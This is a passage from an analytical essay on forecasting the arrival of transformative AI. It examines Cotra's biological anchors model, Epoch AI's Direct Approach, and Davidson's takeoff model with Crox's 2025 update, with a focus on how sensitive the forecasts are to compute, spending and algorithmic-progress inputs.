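There are reasons to expect a positive correlation. In Epoch AI's framework article, Barnett notes that algorithms and hardware have contributed about equally to progress in several fields, including chess programs and software for solving logic problems. This would be a coincidence if better algorithms came purely from theoretical insight, but less surprising if some algorithms work only on fast hardware or if researchers need a lot of computing power to test new ideas. Barnett treats the conclusion as tentative. He had similarly argued, in reply to Karnofsky, that slower hardware would probably not speed up algorithmic research, because researchers would feel more pressure to find savings but have fewer machines on which to look for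 them.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) builds the link into the calculation. In its notation, S is algorithmic efficiency, C is compute, L is human labor and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI systems perform:

**growth of S per year = [L ÷ (1 − f)]^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)**

The exponents α and ζ describe how much additional labor and compute help, and β describes how much harder further improvements become. If f stays constant and the inputs grow steadily, the equation implies that the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency settles at (α × growth of L + ζ × growth of C) ÷ β. If ζ were half of β, for example, compute that grew 0.2 OOM a year faster than expected would also add 0.1 OOM a year of algorithmic progress, so an uncertainty of 0.2 in compute would become 0.3 in compute and algorithmic progress combined. Peter Barnett's finding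 that most algorithmic innovations need little compute suggests that the effect is weaker than this, but not that it is absent.

Spending and prices are linked too. Replying to Matthew Barnett's comment, a commenter who works in the chip industry said that the cost of an advanced chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes around 25 years to double. One factory in Taiwan that opened in 2020 cost $17 billion. At those rates, a single factory would cost as much as the world's annual output by about 2080. Another commenter replied that factories have also become more productive, so the cost per chip has stayed roughly level. But chips can keep getting cheaper in this way only while the industry can finance larger factories, so a slump in AI investment could slow both the growth in spending and the fall in the price of compute.

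Other links between inputs run in the opposite direction. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* quotes forecasters in a 2022 tournament who expected cheaper compute and better algorithms to reduce what developers spend on a training run. If they were right, changes in spending would partly offset the effect of an unexpected change in compute prices. Spending has since risen while compute and algorithms improved, which gives their argument little support, but it may apply once developers find that larger models no longer pay for themselves.

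Correlation also distorts the measurements on which the distributions are based. *Selection bias in observational estimates of algorithmic progress* considers the case where, among models released in the same year, those with the most compute also have the best algorithms. A statistical analysis then attributes some of the algorithms' contribution to compute, so it underestimates algorithmic progress. If the smaller models have the best algorithms instead, the estimate is too high.

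A forecaster must make a similar choice about growth in successive years. The toy formula assumes one unknown rate that applies forever. Suppose instead that growth varies by 0.3 OOM from year to year, and that each year is independent of the last. Years of fast and slow growth then largely cancel, and the accumulated uncertainty is *s* × √*t* instead of *s* × *t*. The probability by 2035 falls from 14% to 11%, and the probability by 2075 rises from 70% to 94%. A simulation that draws a new rate every year can therefore appear to include uncertainty about growth while removing most of it. Hobbhahn's suggestion of distributions that change over time lies somewhere between the two, with rates that drift but aren't redrawn from scratch each year.

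Progress toward TAI could accelerate the inputs, as AI systems take over part of the research or enlarge the economy that pays for training. Tom Davidson's takeoff model, which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) places among the successors to Cotra's report, includes such effects. According to Epoch AI's framework article, the model reaches full automation around 2040 by default and in 2053 without the effects of partial automation. Independent distributions for each input are not automatically the cautious choice, because models without this feedback can, as Epoch AI acknowledges, produce distributions that are too wide and overstate the chance of especially long timelines.

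### A model with distributions throughout

Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, released in 2023, does much of what Barnett had asked for. He and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu developed the framework behind it. The model uses Monte Carlo simulation: a computer runs the same calculation many times, each time drawing new values at random from the inputs' distributions. In each run, TAI counts as achievable in the first year in which

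**algorithmic gain × investment × FLOP per dollar > requirement**

P(Y) is the percentage of runs in which this has happened by year Y. If it has happened by then in 570 of 1,000 runs, P(Y) is 57%.

The requirement comes from a scaling law instead of a brain. DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted a formula to their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word):

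**loss = E + A ÷ N^0.34 + B ÷ D^0.28**

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. In the original fit, A is about 406 and B is about 411, though Epoch AI's post gives 306 for A. E is the loss a perfect model would still have, because human writing is never fully predictable. The rest of the loss measures how much the model's text differs statistically from human text.

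Epoch AI uses this difference to test competence. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* explains the idea as a game in which a judge reads text and decides whether a scientist or an AI wrote it. If the AI were a worse scientist, its papers would show it, so an AI whose papers are indistinguishable from a scientist's must be at least as competent. Epoch AI considers automating science the most likely way for software to become transformative. The assumption that lesser competence would show in the text is easier to accept for the content of a paper than for the laboratory work behind it.

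An ideal judge who starts with even odds would need about 2.2 ÷ (loss − E) tokens to become 90% sure, since 2.2 is the natural logarithm of nine-to-one odds. Two further inputs turn this into a requirement. The first is how much text the AI must produce before a human judge can reliably detect it. Epoch AI's 80% range is 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, with a median of about 21,000, or nearly four average-length scientific papers. The second is a slowdown factor, which is how many times as much text a human judge needs as an ideal one. Its median is 53, and Epoch AI calls it perhaps the most subjective input. Both estimates come from polls of Epoch AI's own staff.

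The median inputs give a rough idea of the result. If a human judge needs 21,000 tokens, an ideal judge needs about 400, so the reducible part of the loss has to fall to roughly 0.0055. Under the scaling law, the model that reaches this loss with the least compute has 2 × 10^15 parameters and is trained on 2 × 10^18 tokens. At about six FLOP per parameter per token, training it takes some 3 × 10^34 FLOP, which happens to match the median of Cotra's medium-horizon anchor. This calculation extends the law far beyond the models DeepMind used to derive it.

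Small differences in the two judgments have large effects on the compute requirement. Cutting the reducible loss to a tenth takes 2.9 OOM more parameters and 3.6 OOM more data, so a tenfold stricter test raises the requirement by 6.5 OOM. When Convergence Analysis made the test ten times as long, the median date moved from 2033 to 2057. The distributions for the two judgments have a combined standard deviation of just over 1 OOM, which becomes about 7 OOM in the requirement, even before allowing for uncertainty about the scaling law.

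Imitating a scientist's writing is one way to automate science, but probably not the one that needs the least compute, so the method gives a soft upper bound. To allow for this, Epoch AI then moves every value closer to 10^25 FLOP, reducing its distance in OOM to five-sevenths of what it was. In the rough calculation, this lowers the median from 3 × 10^34 to about 5 × 10^31 FLOP and the standard deviation from 7 OOM to 5. The toy example and two of Cotra's anchors also have a standard deviation of 5 OOM, so the requirement is about as uncertain as before, even though measured scaling laws have replaced the biology. Barnett's own estimate in May 2023 was narrower, around 10^32 FLOP with a standard deviation of 3 OOM. *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, an early outline of the approach, gives a central range of 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP and an upper bound of about 10^40.

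The other adjustment accounts for the absence of TAI so far. Epoch AI treats the arrival of TAI as a chance event that becomes more likely each year as training runs grow. If a run uses all the required compute, TAI arrives at an average rate of once a year. For smaller runs, the rate is proportional to the 0.3 power of the share of required compute they use, so a run with a hundredth of the requirement has about a quarter of that rate. Epoch AI assumes eight years of runs at 10^17 FLOP, two years at 10^23 and one year at 10^25. A requirement of 10^25 FLOP then keeps about 22% of its original probability before rescaling, and one of 10^27 keeps 68%. Cotra's cut kept 50% and 100% at the same points. Epoch AI's adjustment is more gradual and lowers the probability of every requirement at least slightly before rescaling.

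The remaining inputs have these distributions:

| Input | Growth (80% range) | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run, $61 million in 2023 | 146% to 246% a year | 0.0137% to 1.46% of world output |
| World output | 0.4% to 4.75% a year | None |
| Algorithmic efficiency in computer vision | 0.24 to 0.78 OOM a year | See below |
| Share of that progress that carries over to TAI | Multiplier of about 0.36 to 1.24 | See below |
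| Gains from specialized hardware, on top of ordinary chip progress | 0.04 to 0.25 OOM a year | 250-fold |

The cap on total algorithmic progress is itself uncertain, with a median of about 5 OOM and an 80% range from 2 to 12. The highest of Cotra's caps was 5 OOM. A formula keeps spending and algorithmic efficiency below their caps:

**capped value = cap × (1 − e^(−uncapped value ÷ cap))**

The formula leaves small uncapped values almost unchanged. An uncapped value equal to the cap becomes 63% of the cap, and one three times the cap becomes 95% of it. A run that draws a low spending cap will slow down years before one that draws a high cap, which a single curve can't show.

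In a run with every input near its middle value, spending grows almost threefold a year and would reach $121 billion in 2030, but the median cap limits it to about $89 billion. A dollar bought 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2023. If ordinary chip progress adds 0.12 OOM a year, as in Cotra's forecast, and specialization adds 0.10, a dollar buys 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP in 2030. The $89 billion therefore buys 1.2 × 10^30 physical FLOP. Algorithms improve by 0.27 OOM a year, or about 70-fold in seven years, which raises effective compute to roughly 9 × 10^31 FLOP. That is close to the median requirement, so this run reaches TAI around the end of the decade.

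Epoch AI gives a 57% chance of TAI by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100, with a median of 2029. It presents these figures as the output of an extrapolation, not as its considered view. The distribution is heavily skewed, with a 10th percentile of 2025, four years before the median, and a 90th percentile of 2084, 55 years after it. In most runs, available compute either reaches the requirement during the rapid growth of the 2020s or hits its caps first and stays short of it for decades.

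If we update on TAI not having arrived by 2025, as in the toy example, we remove the earliest tenth of those runs, and the probability of TAI by 2030 falls from 57% to about 52%. Until January 2024, Epoch AI rescaled the distribution so that TAI always arrived by 2100, which would raise the current 57% to 63%.

Epoch AI's post contains two sets of growth rates, one in the main text and one in the appendix. The appendix gives spending growth of 34% to 91% a year and a base rate of algorithmic progress of 0.35 to 0.75 OOM a year, but the list of updates shows that both are old defaults. Epoch AI replaced the algorithmic range in July 2023 and the spending range in October 2023, when it switched from the trend for the very largest runs to the trend for all significant ones. Hadshar reports a median of 2036 with the older spending range, so the published median of 2029 was most likely calculated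 with the faster rates in the main text.

At the midpoint of the older range, the biggest run in 2030 would cost $1.8 billion instead of $89 billion. The newer range has been more accurate so far. It implies about $530 million for 2025, compared with $160 million under the older one, while a run the size of Grok 4's would have used up roughly $1 billion of hardware. The appendix's formula for specialized hardware also appears to contain a misprint. It takes the larger of the accumulated gain and the 250-fold cap, when it should take the smaller, so as written it would apply the full 250-fold gain from the start.

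Random sampling also adds noise. With 1,000 runs, a true probability of 57% would typically come out between 55% and 59%. Hadshar therefore averaged five simulations for each result. She discarded three of about fifty simulations because their medians fell after 2100, which she and Epoch AI's staff attributed to a glitch. More runs reduce the noise but can't correct a poorly chosen distribution.

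The model also draws the growth rates for spending and algorithms once per run, which preserves the long-term uncertainty that yearly draws would average away. It draws its inputs independently, so a run with fast hardware progress is no more likely than any other to have fast algorithmic progress. Independence causes a problem in the scaling law. DeepMind estimated the law's constants jointly from the same models, so an error in one can offset an error in another within the range of the data. Drawing them separately produces combinations that would fit those models badly, and the mismatch becomes enormous far outside that range. Lowering the exponent on data from 0.28 to 0.23, one standard deviation in Epoch AI's distribution, multiplies the data requirement by about 10,000 in the rough calculation.

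The constants also show that a narrow distribution helps little when its center is wrong. Epoch AI gave B a mean of 411 and a standard deviation of 25, which matches the standard error that Convergence Analysis lists for DeepMind's fit. In 2024, Epoch AI's researchers reconstructed DeepMind's data from a published graph and found that a standard error that small would have required about 600,000 data points, while DeepMind probably had about 400. Their new estimate of B was 2,085, with a standard error of 1,293. The new estimate is 67 of the old standard deviations above the old mean, so no realistic number of simulation runs would have drawn it. When Convergence Analysis entered the new constants in a related version of the model, the median requirement fell by about two OOM.

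## Which inputs move the forecast

An input can make a forecast wrong because the date responds strongly to it or because the forecaster's guess was far off. Sensitivity analysis measures how strongly the date responds. It can also help identify a bad guess, but only if the forecaster tries values far enough from that guess. Several people have put their own inputs into Cotra's model and its successors, and their results show how such changes affect the forecast.

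### Ways to measure sensitivity

The simplest way to measure an input's effect on the forecast is to change it and hold the others fixed. In the toy example, a gap of 10 OOM closes at 0.37 OOM a year, and the median is 2052. Lowering the requirement by 1 OOM moves the median 2.7 years earlier. Raising growth by 0.1 OOM a year moves it almost 6 years earlier, about as much as lowering the requirement by 2 OOM.

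A fair comparison of the two inputs requires moving each across its plausible range. The requirement in the toy example has a standard deviation of 5 OOM, and a change of that size shifts the forecast by 13.5 years. Changing the growth rate can matter at least as much. Effective compute has recently grown about 10.7-fold a year, or 1.03 OOM, according to Astral Codex Ten. At that rate the gap closes in less than 10 years and the median is about 2035. At the original growth rate, the requirement would have to be more than 6 OOM lower to give the same date.

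Changing one input at a time misses interactions. The wait is the gap divided by the growth rate, so the effect of changing one depends on the other. Each additional order of magnitude (OOM) of required compute adds 2.7 years at the original growth rate, slightly less than one year at 10.7-fold annual growth, and almost six years at 0.17 OOM a year.

Changing all the inputs together captures the interactions between them but doesn't show which input moved the forecast. It can also make the range of outcomes look too wide. Suppose a forecaster sets three inputs to values that each have a 5% chance of being that favorable or better. The chance that all three turn out so well is 5% if they always move together, but only one in 8,000 if they are independent.

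Another method starts from distributions and divides the variance of the result, which is its squared standard deviation, among the inputs. Suppose the growth rates in the toy example have standard deviations of 0.30 OOM a year for algorithms, 0.15 for spending and 0.05 for the price of compute. If the inputs are independent and each rate stays constant, the variance of the gap after *t* years is:

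**variance = 5² + (0.30t)² + (0.15t)² + (0.05t)²**

Each term's share of the total is that input's share of the uncertainty:

| Input | Share in 2035 | Share in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | 68% | 26% |
| Algorithmic progress | 25% | 58% |
| Spending | 6% | 15% |
| Price of compute | 1% | 2% |

The compute requirement is the most important input for earlier years and algorithmic progress is for later ones, so a forecaster who ranks the inputs has to say which year the ranking refers to.

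This method depends entirely on the distributions the forecaster enters. A point estimate contributes no variance, however wrong it is, so nearly all the variance in Cotra's published model would come from the requirement. Astral Codex Ten suggests that with distributions, a formal sensitivity analysis could have identified algorithmic progress as a crucial input, but that would have worked only if the distribution was wide. Cotra's halving times for the different anchors run from 2 to 3.5 years. If she had used that spread as a 90% range for the rate, the rate would have contributed about 1% of the variance in the toy example by 2052. A one-at-a-time test with a bold value, such as a threefold gain each year, would have revealed more.

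### What happened when forecasters changed the inputs

Cotra's own range of medians ran from 2040 to 2080. In the toy example, a median of 2040 takes growth of about 4.6-fold a year, less than half the rate since measured. Other people's inputs moved the dates by similar or larger amounts:

| Model and change | New inputs | Original result | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's model with tournament forecasts from 2022 | Spending doubles every 8.4 years instead of 2.5, from $35 million instead of $1 billion; price halves every 4.1 years instead of 2.5; algorithmic halving time of 1.6 years instead of 2 to 3.5 | 46% by 2050 | 20% by 2050; median about 2090 |
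| Cotra's model with Hobbhahn's inputs, 2022 | Model 1.5 OOM smaller; algorithmic halving time of 1.3 to 1.6 years; price halves every 2.8 years; new anchor weights | Median 2052 | Median 2036 |
| Direct Approach with tournament forecasts, August 2023 | Spending grows 6% to 11% a year instead of 34% to 91%; slower algorithmic progress | Median 2036 | Median 2065 |
| Direct Approach as revised by January 2024 | Spending grows 146% to 246% a year instead of 34% to 91%; slightly faster algorithmic progress; corrections to the model | Median 2036 | Median 2029 |
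| Davidson's model with new growth rates, 2025 | Effective compute grows about 12-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold | Full automation in 2040 | 2034 |
| Davidson's model with a lower requirement, 2025 | 2 × 10^32 FLOP instead of 10^36 | 2040 | 2032 |
| Davidson's model with both changes, 2025 | Both of the above | 2040 | 2028 |

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, who had strong records in earlier forecasting contests. Hadshar entered the superforecasters' median answers to three questions into Cotra's spreadsheet. Each median came from 31 or 32 superforecasters. Nobody had asked them about the compute requirement, so Hadshar kept Cotra's estimate of it.

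The probability that the necessary compute would be affordable by 2050 fell from 46% to about 20%, and the probability for 2100 fell from 78% to 60%. Hadshar found that slower growth in spending was the biggest cause, and that a slower decline in the price of compute also contributed a lot.

The toy example gives the same ranking. On its own, slower growth in spending delays the median by 12 years. The smaller starting budget and the slower fall in prices each delay it by about 4, and faster algorithmic progress brings it forward by about 5. These effects add up to a delay of about 15 years, but all four changes together delay the median by only 11 or 12, to about 2064. In Cotra's own model the median moves much further, to about 2090, because her caps make the probability rise very slowly after mid-century.

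Hadshar also ran the model with extreme answers. The most aggressive run used the 5th or 95th percentile answer to each question, whichever made TAI more likely, and gave a 32% chance of TAI by 2050. The most conservative run gave 7%. Hadshar treats these as the ends of a 90% confidence interval, which is correct only if the inputs move together. If they are independent, the interval should be narrower. Of the tournament inputs, only the experts' most aggressive answers gave a higher probability than Cotra's own inputs, at about 51% by 2050.

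Some of the disagreement arose because the tournament asked about different quantities from the ones Cotra estimated. It asked for a chip's retail price, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get. It also asked about algorithmic progress on ImageNet, where Cotra expected faster gains than on a transformative model. Hadshar tested the effect of this second difference by lengthening the superforecasters' halving time from 1.6 to 2.7 years, and the results hardly changed.

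The superforecasters' spending forecast was far too low. Their median for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million. Hadshar cites an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-4 cost about $50 million to train in August 2022, so a developer had probably exceeded the forecast before the tournament closed. On their path, no run would cost $1 billion until about 2065, but Grok 4 used up roughly $1 billion worth of hardware in 2025. The experiment shows how much the model depends on spending, but it gives little reason to accept the later date.

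The superforecasters expected TAI even later than Cotra's model predicted with their inputs. In a survey after the tournament, their median probability of TAI by 2070 was 3.75%, compared with about 35% from the model. The survey defined TAI as world output rising more than 15% above its previous peak within a year. The superforecasters evidently disagreed with other parts of the model too, or doubted that affordable compute would lead to such growth.

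Hadshar repeated the exercise with Epoch AI's Direct Approach model. The superforecasters' inputs cut the probability of transformative AI by 2050 from 70% to 38%, while the experts' inputs gave 49% and a median of 2052. When Hadshar changed one input at a time, spending growth again had the largest effect, closely followed by algorithmic progress. The initial cost of a training run hardly mattered, because the difference between $35 million and $60 million is less than a quarter of an order of magnitude.

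The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra but slower progress than Epoch AI, so using their forecast made TAI earlier in Cotra's model and later in Epoch AI's. The effect of changing an input depends on the value it replaces.

**Hobbhahn's inputs.** The biggest change in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* was arguably to model size. Cotra assumed a transformative model would need ten times the brain's computation per second. Hobbhahn assumed about a third of the brain's rate, a reduction of 1.5 orders of magnitude. He argued that humans learn inefficiently because they can't train on as much data as AI models can or combine the experience of many copies, so they evolved bigger brains to compensate.

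Each OOM of model size adds about two OOM of training compute, so his change lowers the main anchors by about 3 OOM. In the toy example, that alone moves the median 8 years earlier. His assumption of faster algorithmic progress alone moves it 6 years earlier, and his assumption of slower hardware progress moves it about 1 year later. Together, the three changes bring the median to about 2040.

He also changed the weights of the anchors. He cut the evolution anchor from 10% to 3% because training by gradual adjustment is much more efficient than natural selection, and he cut the genome anchor from 10% to 1% because he saw little reason to equate bytes of DNA with parameters. He doubled the lifetime anchor to 10% and gave smaller increases to the other three. Because he changed everything together, we can't tell how much the algorithms contributed to the 16-year difference between his median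 and Cotra's.

Hobbhahn's more aggressive version had a median of about 2032. By December 2023, he thought even that was too late and gave 2030 or earlier as his median for artificial general intelligence (AGI). He distinguished AGI from transformative AI because he was unsure how quickly powerful AI would affect the economy.

**Epoch AI's revisions.** The change in the Direct Approach median from 2036 to 2029 also had several causes. Hadshar published the 2036 median on August 20, 2023. Three days later, Epoch AI fixed a fault in its random number generation and a bug that had produced extremely low requirements in a few runs. Fixing the bug would tend to make the median later. On October 20, Epoch AI raised the growth rates for spending and algorithms. On January 9, 2024, it stopped forcing every run to reach TAI by 2100, which also tends to make the median later.

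The earlier date must therefore come from the October revision. At the midpoints of the two ranges, spending growth rose from 0.21 to 0.47 OOM a year. Counting only the share that carries over to TAI, algorithmic progress sped up by about 0.05 OOM a year. Spending thus accounted for more than four-fifths of the extra growth.

### Davidson's model and Crox's update

Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model adds feedback to Cotra's approach. It starts with an estimate of the compute needed for full automation and tracks the share of economic tasks that AI could perform as effective compute grows. Davidson's central estimates are that going from 1% to 20% of tasks takes 2 orders of magnitude more effective compute, and going from 20% to 100% takes another 4.

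In the model, once AI can perform a substantial share of tasks, investors put far more money into chips and training, and AI systems do part of the research on hardware and algorithms. Both changes speed up AI's growth. With the standard settings, full automation comes around 2040.

John Crox updated the model in February 2025, using Epoch AI's measurements of growth since 2020. Physical training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold, for a combined growth of roughly 12-fold a year. Davidson's settings had implied about 2.5-fold. Changing only these growth rates moved the forecast for full automation from 2040 to late 2034.

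Crox also lowered the estimate of the compute needed for full automation. He judged that AI systems of late 2024 could perform about 2.5% of AI research tasks and estimated that the best of them had taken about 10^27 FLOP of effective compute to train. Going from 1% to 100% of tasks takes 6 orders of magnitude more compute, and a system at 2.5% has covered about 0.6 orders of magnitude. Adding the remaining 5.4 to 10^27 FLOP puts full automation at about 2 × 10^32 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, compared with Davidson's 10^36. This change alone moved the date from 2040 to 2032.

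With both changes, the date was late 2028, 12 years earlier than Davidson's. The separate effects were 6 and 8 years, which add up to 14. The 2-year difference is again an interaction, because a lower requirement saves fewer years when compute grows faster.

Crox acknowledged that the 2.5% figure is hard to support with evidence. Starting from 1% or 10% instead would change the requirement by less than one order of magnitude (OOM), so the exact percentage matters less than the 6 OOM between 1% and 100%. In his conservative scenario, Crox increased that distance to 8 OOM, assumed slower growth and got a date of about 2035. His aggressive scenario used 4.5 OOM and reached full automation by the end of 2026, which now looks far too early.

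### Was algorithmic progress the mistake that mattered?

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks Cotra got nearly everything right except algorithmic progress. He argues that correcting that one input would have brought her forecast very close to the dates people now consider likely. He also says that Crox's recalculation with Epoch AI's numbers gave a date of 2030 for AGI.

In Crox's separate runs, correcting the growth rates of both physical compute and algorithms alone put full automation in 2034. Getting close to 2030 also meant lowering the compute requirement, which by itself moved the date slightly more than growth did. Alexander argues that differences between the anchors hardly matter on a scale of 12 OOM, but Crox's reduction of almost 4 OOM moved the date 8 years earlier.

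Alexander's growth figures differ from Crox's too. He writes that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. Since he gives their algorithmic progress as 1.3-fold, physical compute must account for about 2.8-fold. The division of the error changes considerably with the baseline:

| Source of figures | Expected yearly growth | Observed yearly growth | Share of the error due to algorithms |
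|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander | 3.6-fold (physical 2.8, algorithms 1.3) | 10.7-fold (physical 3.6, algorithms 3) | About three-quarters |
| Crox, for Davidson's model | 2.5-fold (physical 2, algorithms 1.2) | 12-fold (physical 4, algorithms 3) | A little over half |
| Toy example, with Alexander's observed growth | 2.3-fold (physical 1.9, algorithms 1.3) | 10.7-fold (physical 3.6, algorithms 3) | A little over half |

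The shares are based on errors measured in orders of magnitude per year. If Cotra had expected steady growth of 3.6-fold a year, the gap in the toy model would close in 2043, nine years before her published median.

Cotra expected growth in spending to slow sharply in 2025. Including the effect of cheaper chips, her forecast implies that physical compute would grow about fivefold a year before then and 1.9-fold a year afterward. Alexander's 2.8-fold lies between these rates. Observed growth is below her earlier rate but above her later one, so whether she seems too optimistic or too pessimistic about compute depends on which rate is used for the comparison.

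Comparing levels avoids this problem. Her forecast of the largest training run in 2025 was within about 0.1 OOM of the estimate for Grok 4. But algorithmic progress of threefold a year would have reduced the compute required by 2.4 OOM between 2020 and 2025, and she allowed for 0.4 to 0.75. Alexander is therefore right that algorithms account for nearly all the error in effective compute up to 2025. Their share of the error after 2025 depends on whether spending slows as she expected.

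In the toy example, correcting only algorithmic progress to threefold a year brings the median to about 2038. Correcting only the growth of physical compute to 3.6-fold a year brings it to about 2040. The toy example has no spending cap, so these similar results don't show that the two errors are almost equally important. If compute grew 3.6-fold a year until 2040 while its price halved every 2.5 years, a single training run would by then cost more than $3 quadrillion, many times the output of the world economy.

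The simplified mixture of Cotra's anchors gives a better test because it limits spending to 1% of US GDP. The following medians use threefold algorithmic progress from 2020, or physical compute that grows 3.6-fold a year from 2025 until spending reaches that limit:

| Correction | Toy example | Mixture with Cotra's caps on algorithmic progress | Mixture without those caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2052 | 2053 | 2047 |
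| Algorithms only | 2038 | 2051 | 2033 |
| Physical compute only | 2040 | 2052 | 2045 |
| Both | 2035 | 2048 | 2031 |

With Cotra's caps on total algorithmic improvement, faster progress moves the median only two or three years earlier. Even at her slow rates, most of the improvement the caps allow has happened by mid-century, so a faster rate mainly makes the same improvement happen sooner. Without the caps, the faster rate moves the median 14 years earlier, to 2033. Alexander describes the error as one parameter, but it involves both the rate of progress and the total amount possible.

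Removing the caps entirely is a strong assumption. Threefold yearly progress would reduce the requirement by more than 6 OOM by 2033, exceeding both the highest of Cotra's caps and the median of Epoch AI's distribution for the same limit. A realistic correction therefore lies between the last two columns, but its exact position depends on that limit, which nobody has measured.

Correcting physical compute moves the mixture's median by only one to three years, because developers reach the spending cap around the end of 2030. Alexander's ranking of the two errors therefore fits Cotra's model better than it fits the toy example. His claim that one correction would have been enough is true only if that correction also raises or removes the caps.

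A better estimate of algorithmic progress might not have changed Cotra's 2020 forecast. In the discussion of Alexander's article, a commenter suggested that social pressure might already have settled the approximate conclusion, in which case she might have adjusted something else to keep the date plausible. Alexander replied that only one suitable study of algorithmic progress existed at the time, so she had little freedom to choose the rate. He added that her date would still have been far too late even if she had adjusted the study's rate in the other direction. He did not address the anchors' weights. The suggestion of social pressure is hard to test, and the commenter did not accuse her of deliberate distortion.

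### The Moore's law objection

The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist had objected earlier, as Alexander recounts it, that Cotra's whole model was little more than the assumption that Moore's law would continue indefinitely. If compute keeps getting cheaper, a developer will eventually be able to afford any amount of it, even enough to simulate evolution. The elaborate estimates of the brain would then matter much less than they seem to.

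Alexander answers that the model depends on many background assumptions, including that no meteor hits Earth first, and is still useful for calculating a date from them. But a meteor strike this century is very unlikely, while chip prices could quite possibly stop falling steadily. One reason is the rising cost of chip factories, which a commenter raised in the discussion of *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*.

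The simplified mixture can measure how much the forecast depends on each kind of growth. Each row after the first freezes one input at its 2025 value and lets the others follow Cotra's projections:

| Frozen from 2025 | Probability by 2050 | Probability by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45% | 77% |
| Price of compute | 22% | 32% |
| Spending | 25% | 54% |
| Algorithms | 30% | 60% |

Nostalgebraist's objection that the forecast depends mainly on compute getting cheaper is largely right for 2100. If the price of compute doesn't fall, the probability of transformative AI by 2100 drops by more than half, and the median arrival date is after 2100. Spending can't compensate because it can rise only to 1% of GDP, whereas Cotra allows the price of compute to fall by more than 6 orders of magnitude. The objection is weaker for 2050, because freezing spending lowers the probability by almost as much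 as freezing the price of compute.

The objection is weaker for forecasts of the next decade. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, falling chip prices account for only about an eighth of that growth, measured in orders of magnitude. Most of it comes from algorithms and spending. Alexander makes the related point that TAI now seems likely to arrive before Moore's law breaks down.

Nostalgebraist also noted that Cotra had based her forecast of algorithmic progress on one paper about ImageNet and had spent the least time on this part. He complained that "she spent time on the wrong things," not that she lacked candor. Alexander considers the criticism correct in spirit, because a model that looked complicated did depend on one or two rough guesses. The table above doesn't single out algorithms, however, because it shows what happens when progress at Cotra's assumed rate stops. That test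 couldn't show that the assumed rate was much too low and that algorithms would improve three times as fast.

### Does the requirement matter more than growth?

Some critics think the main uncertainty is in the compute requirement rather than in growth rates. One commenter on the tournament comparison called the distribution for the requirement by far the most important input and the most subjective. When he used a distribution he found reasonable and left the rest of Cotra's inputs unchanged, he got a median of about 2030. Getting that median in the toy example would take a reduction of about 8 OOM in the requirement.

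Hadshar agreed that the requirement mattered more but replied that growth could still be decisive for someone who accepted Cotra's distribution, since the tournament's inputs delayed that person's median by about 40 years. Hadshar also wrote in the article that with a low enough requirement, even the tournament's slow growth is compatible with very early TAI. Both claims can be right, because growth matters little when the budget is already close to the requirement but determines most of the wait when the gap is 10 OOM.

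A 2026 reply to Alexander on the forum LessWrong questions whether any correction to the inputs could fix the method. It compares the forecast to a Fermi estimate, which multiplies several rough guesses to estimate an unfamiliar quantity. If five independent guesses are each wrong by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the product is typically wrong by a factor of four or five. But the estimate fails if one of the guesses has no connection with reality. The reply argues that the evolution anchor is such a guess, because the computation in the brains of nematode worms seems to have no bearing on how humans evolved.

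Alexander had defended the anchors by arguing that the highest and lowest cancel out. The reply compares this to an economist who predicts modest growth but also gives substantial probability to the Second Coming and to aliens sharing their technology. The two extremes might cancel, but a prime minister would still seriously doubt the economist's other numbers.

The comparison identifies a real weakness, because errors that cancel at the median can still distort the tails, and most of Cotra's probability of an early date came from the lower anchors. But the comparison doesn't show that the middle of the distribution is wrong. The medium-horizon anchor rests on a separate argument about the human brain and the data needed to train large networks, and that argument doesn't depend on any claim about nematodes.

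The reply also disputes Alexander's claim that progress stayed within the existing paradigm. Since 2024, developers have improved their models partly through test-time compute, the computation a model does when it answers a question. The reply estimates that GPT-5's training compute was at most about 1 OOM above GPT-4's, while earlier generations had each added about 2. If so, some recent progress came from a source that a forecast of training compute doesn't measure. Yudkowsky had predicted that a change of this kind would make Cotra's calculation obsolete.

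Alexander recognizes test-time compute as a break in the trend but considers it too small to explain the model's error. A commenter on the reply gave a reason to agree, arguing that the technique provided about two years of progress almost for free, but that its cost per answer rises so quickly that it soon exceeds the cost of hiring people. That may be true of the earliest and most expensive uses, though falling prices could change it. In Cotra's model, two years of progress at 10.7-fold a year equals about 2 orders of magnitude of effective compute, more than the 1.4 orders of magnitude by which the current boom would put physical compute above her curve in 2030.

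It is too early to conclude, as the reply does, that Cotra's forecast was wrong and Yudkowsky's much better. TAI has not arrived, and her forecast gave it about an 8% chance of being affordable by 2030, so nothing that has happened by 2026 directly contradicts her median. The evidence does contradict the rate of algorithmic progress she assumed, but how many years that error shifts the forecast still depends on the compute requirement and on the caps.

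## From affordable compute to the arrival of transformative AI

Cotra's curve gives the probability that a developer could pay for the necessary training run. To turn this into a probability that TAI exists, a forecaster needs two more numbers for each year:

**P(TAI by Y) = P(Y) × ready(Y) + [1 − P(Y)] × cheaper(Y)**

Here ready(Y) is the chance that TAI has arrived by year Y if the compute is affordable, and cheaper(Y) is the chance that it has arrived by some less expensive route if the compute is not affordable. Cotra did not estimate either number. She acknowledged that she was weighing many considerations together in her head, and that a more careful analysis would treat them separately.

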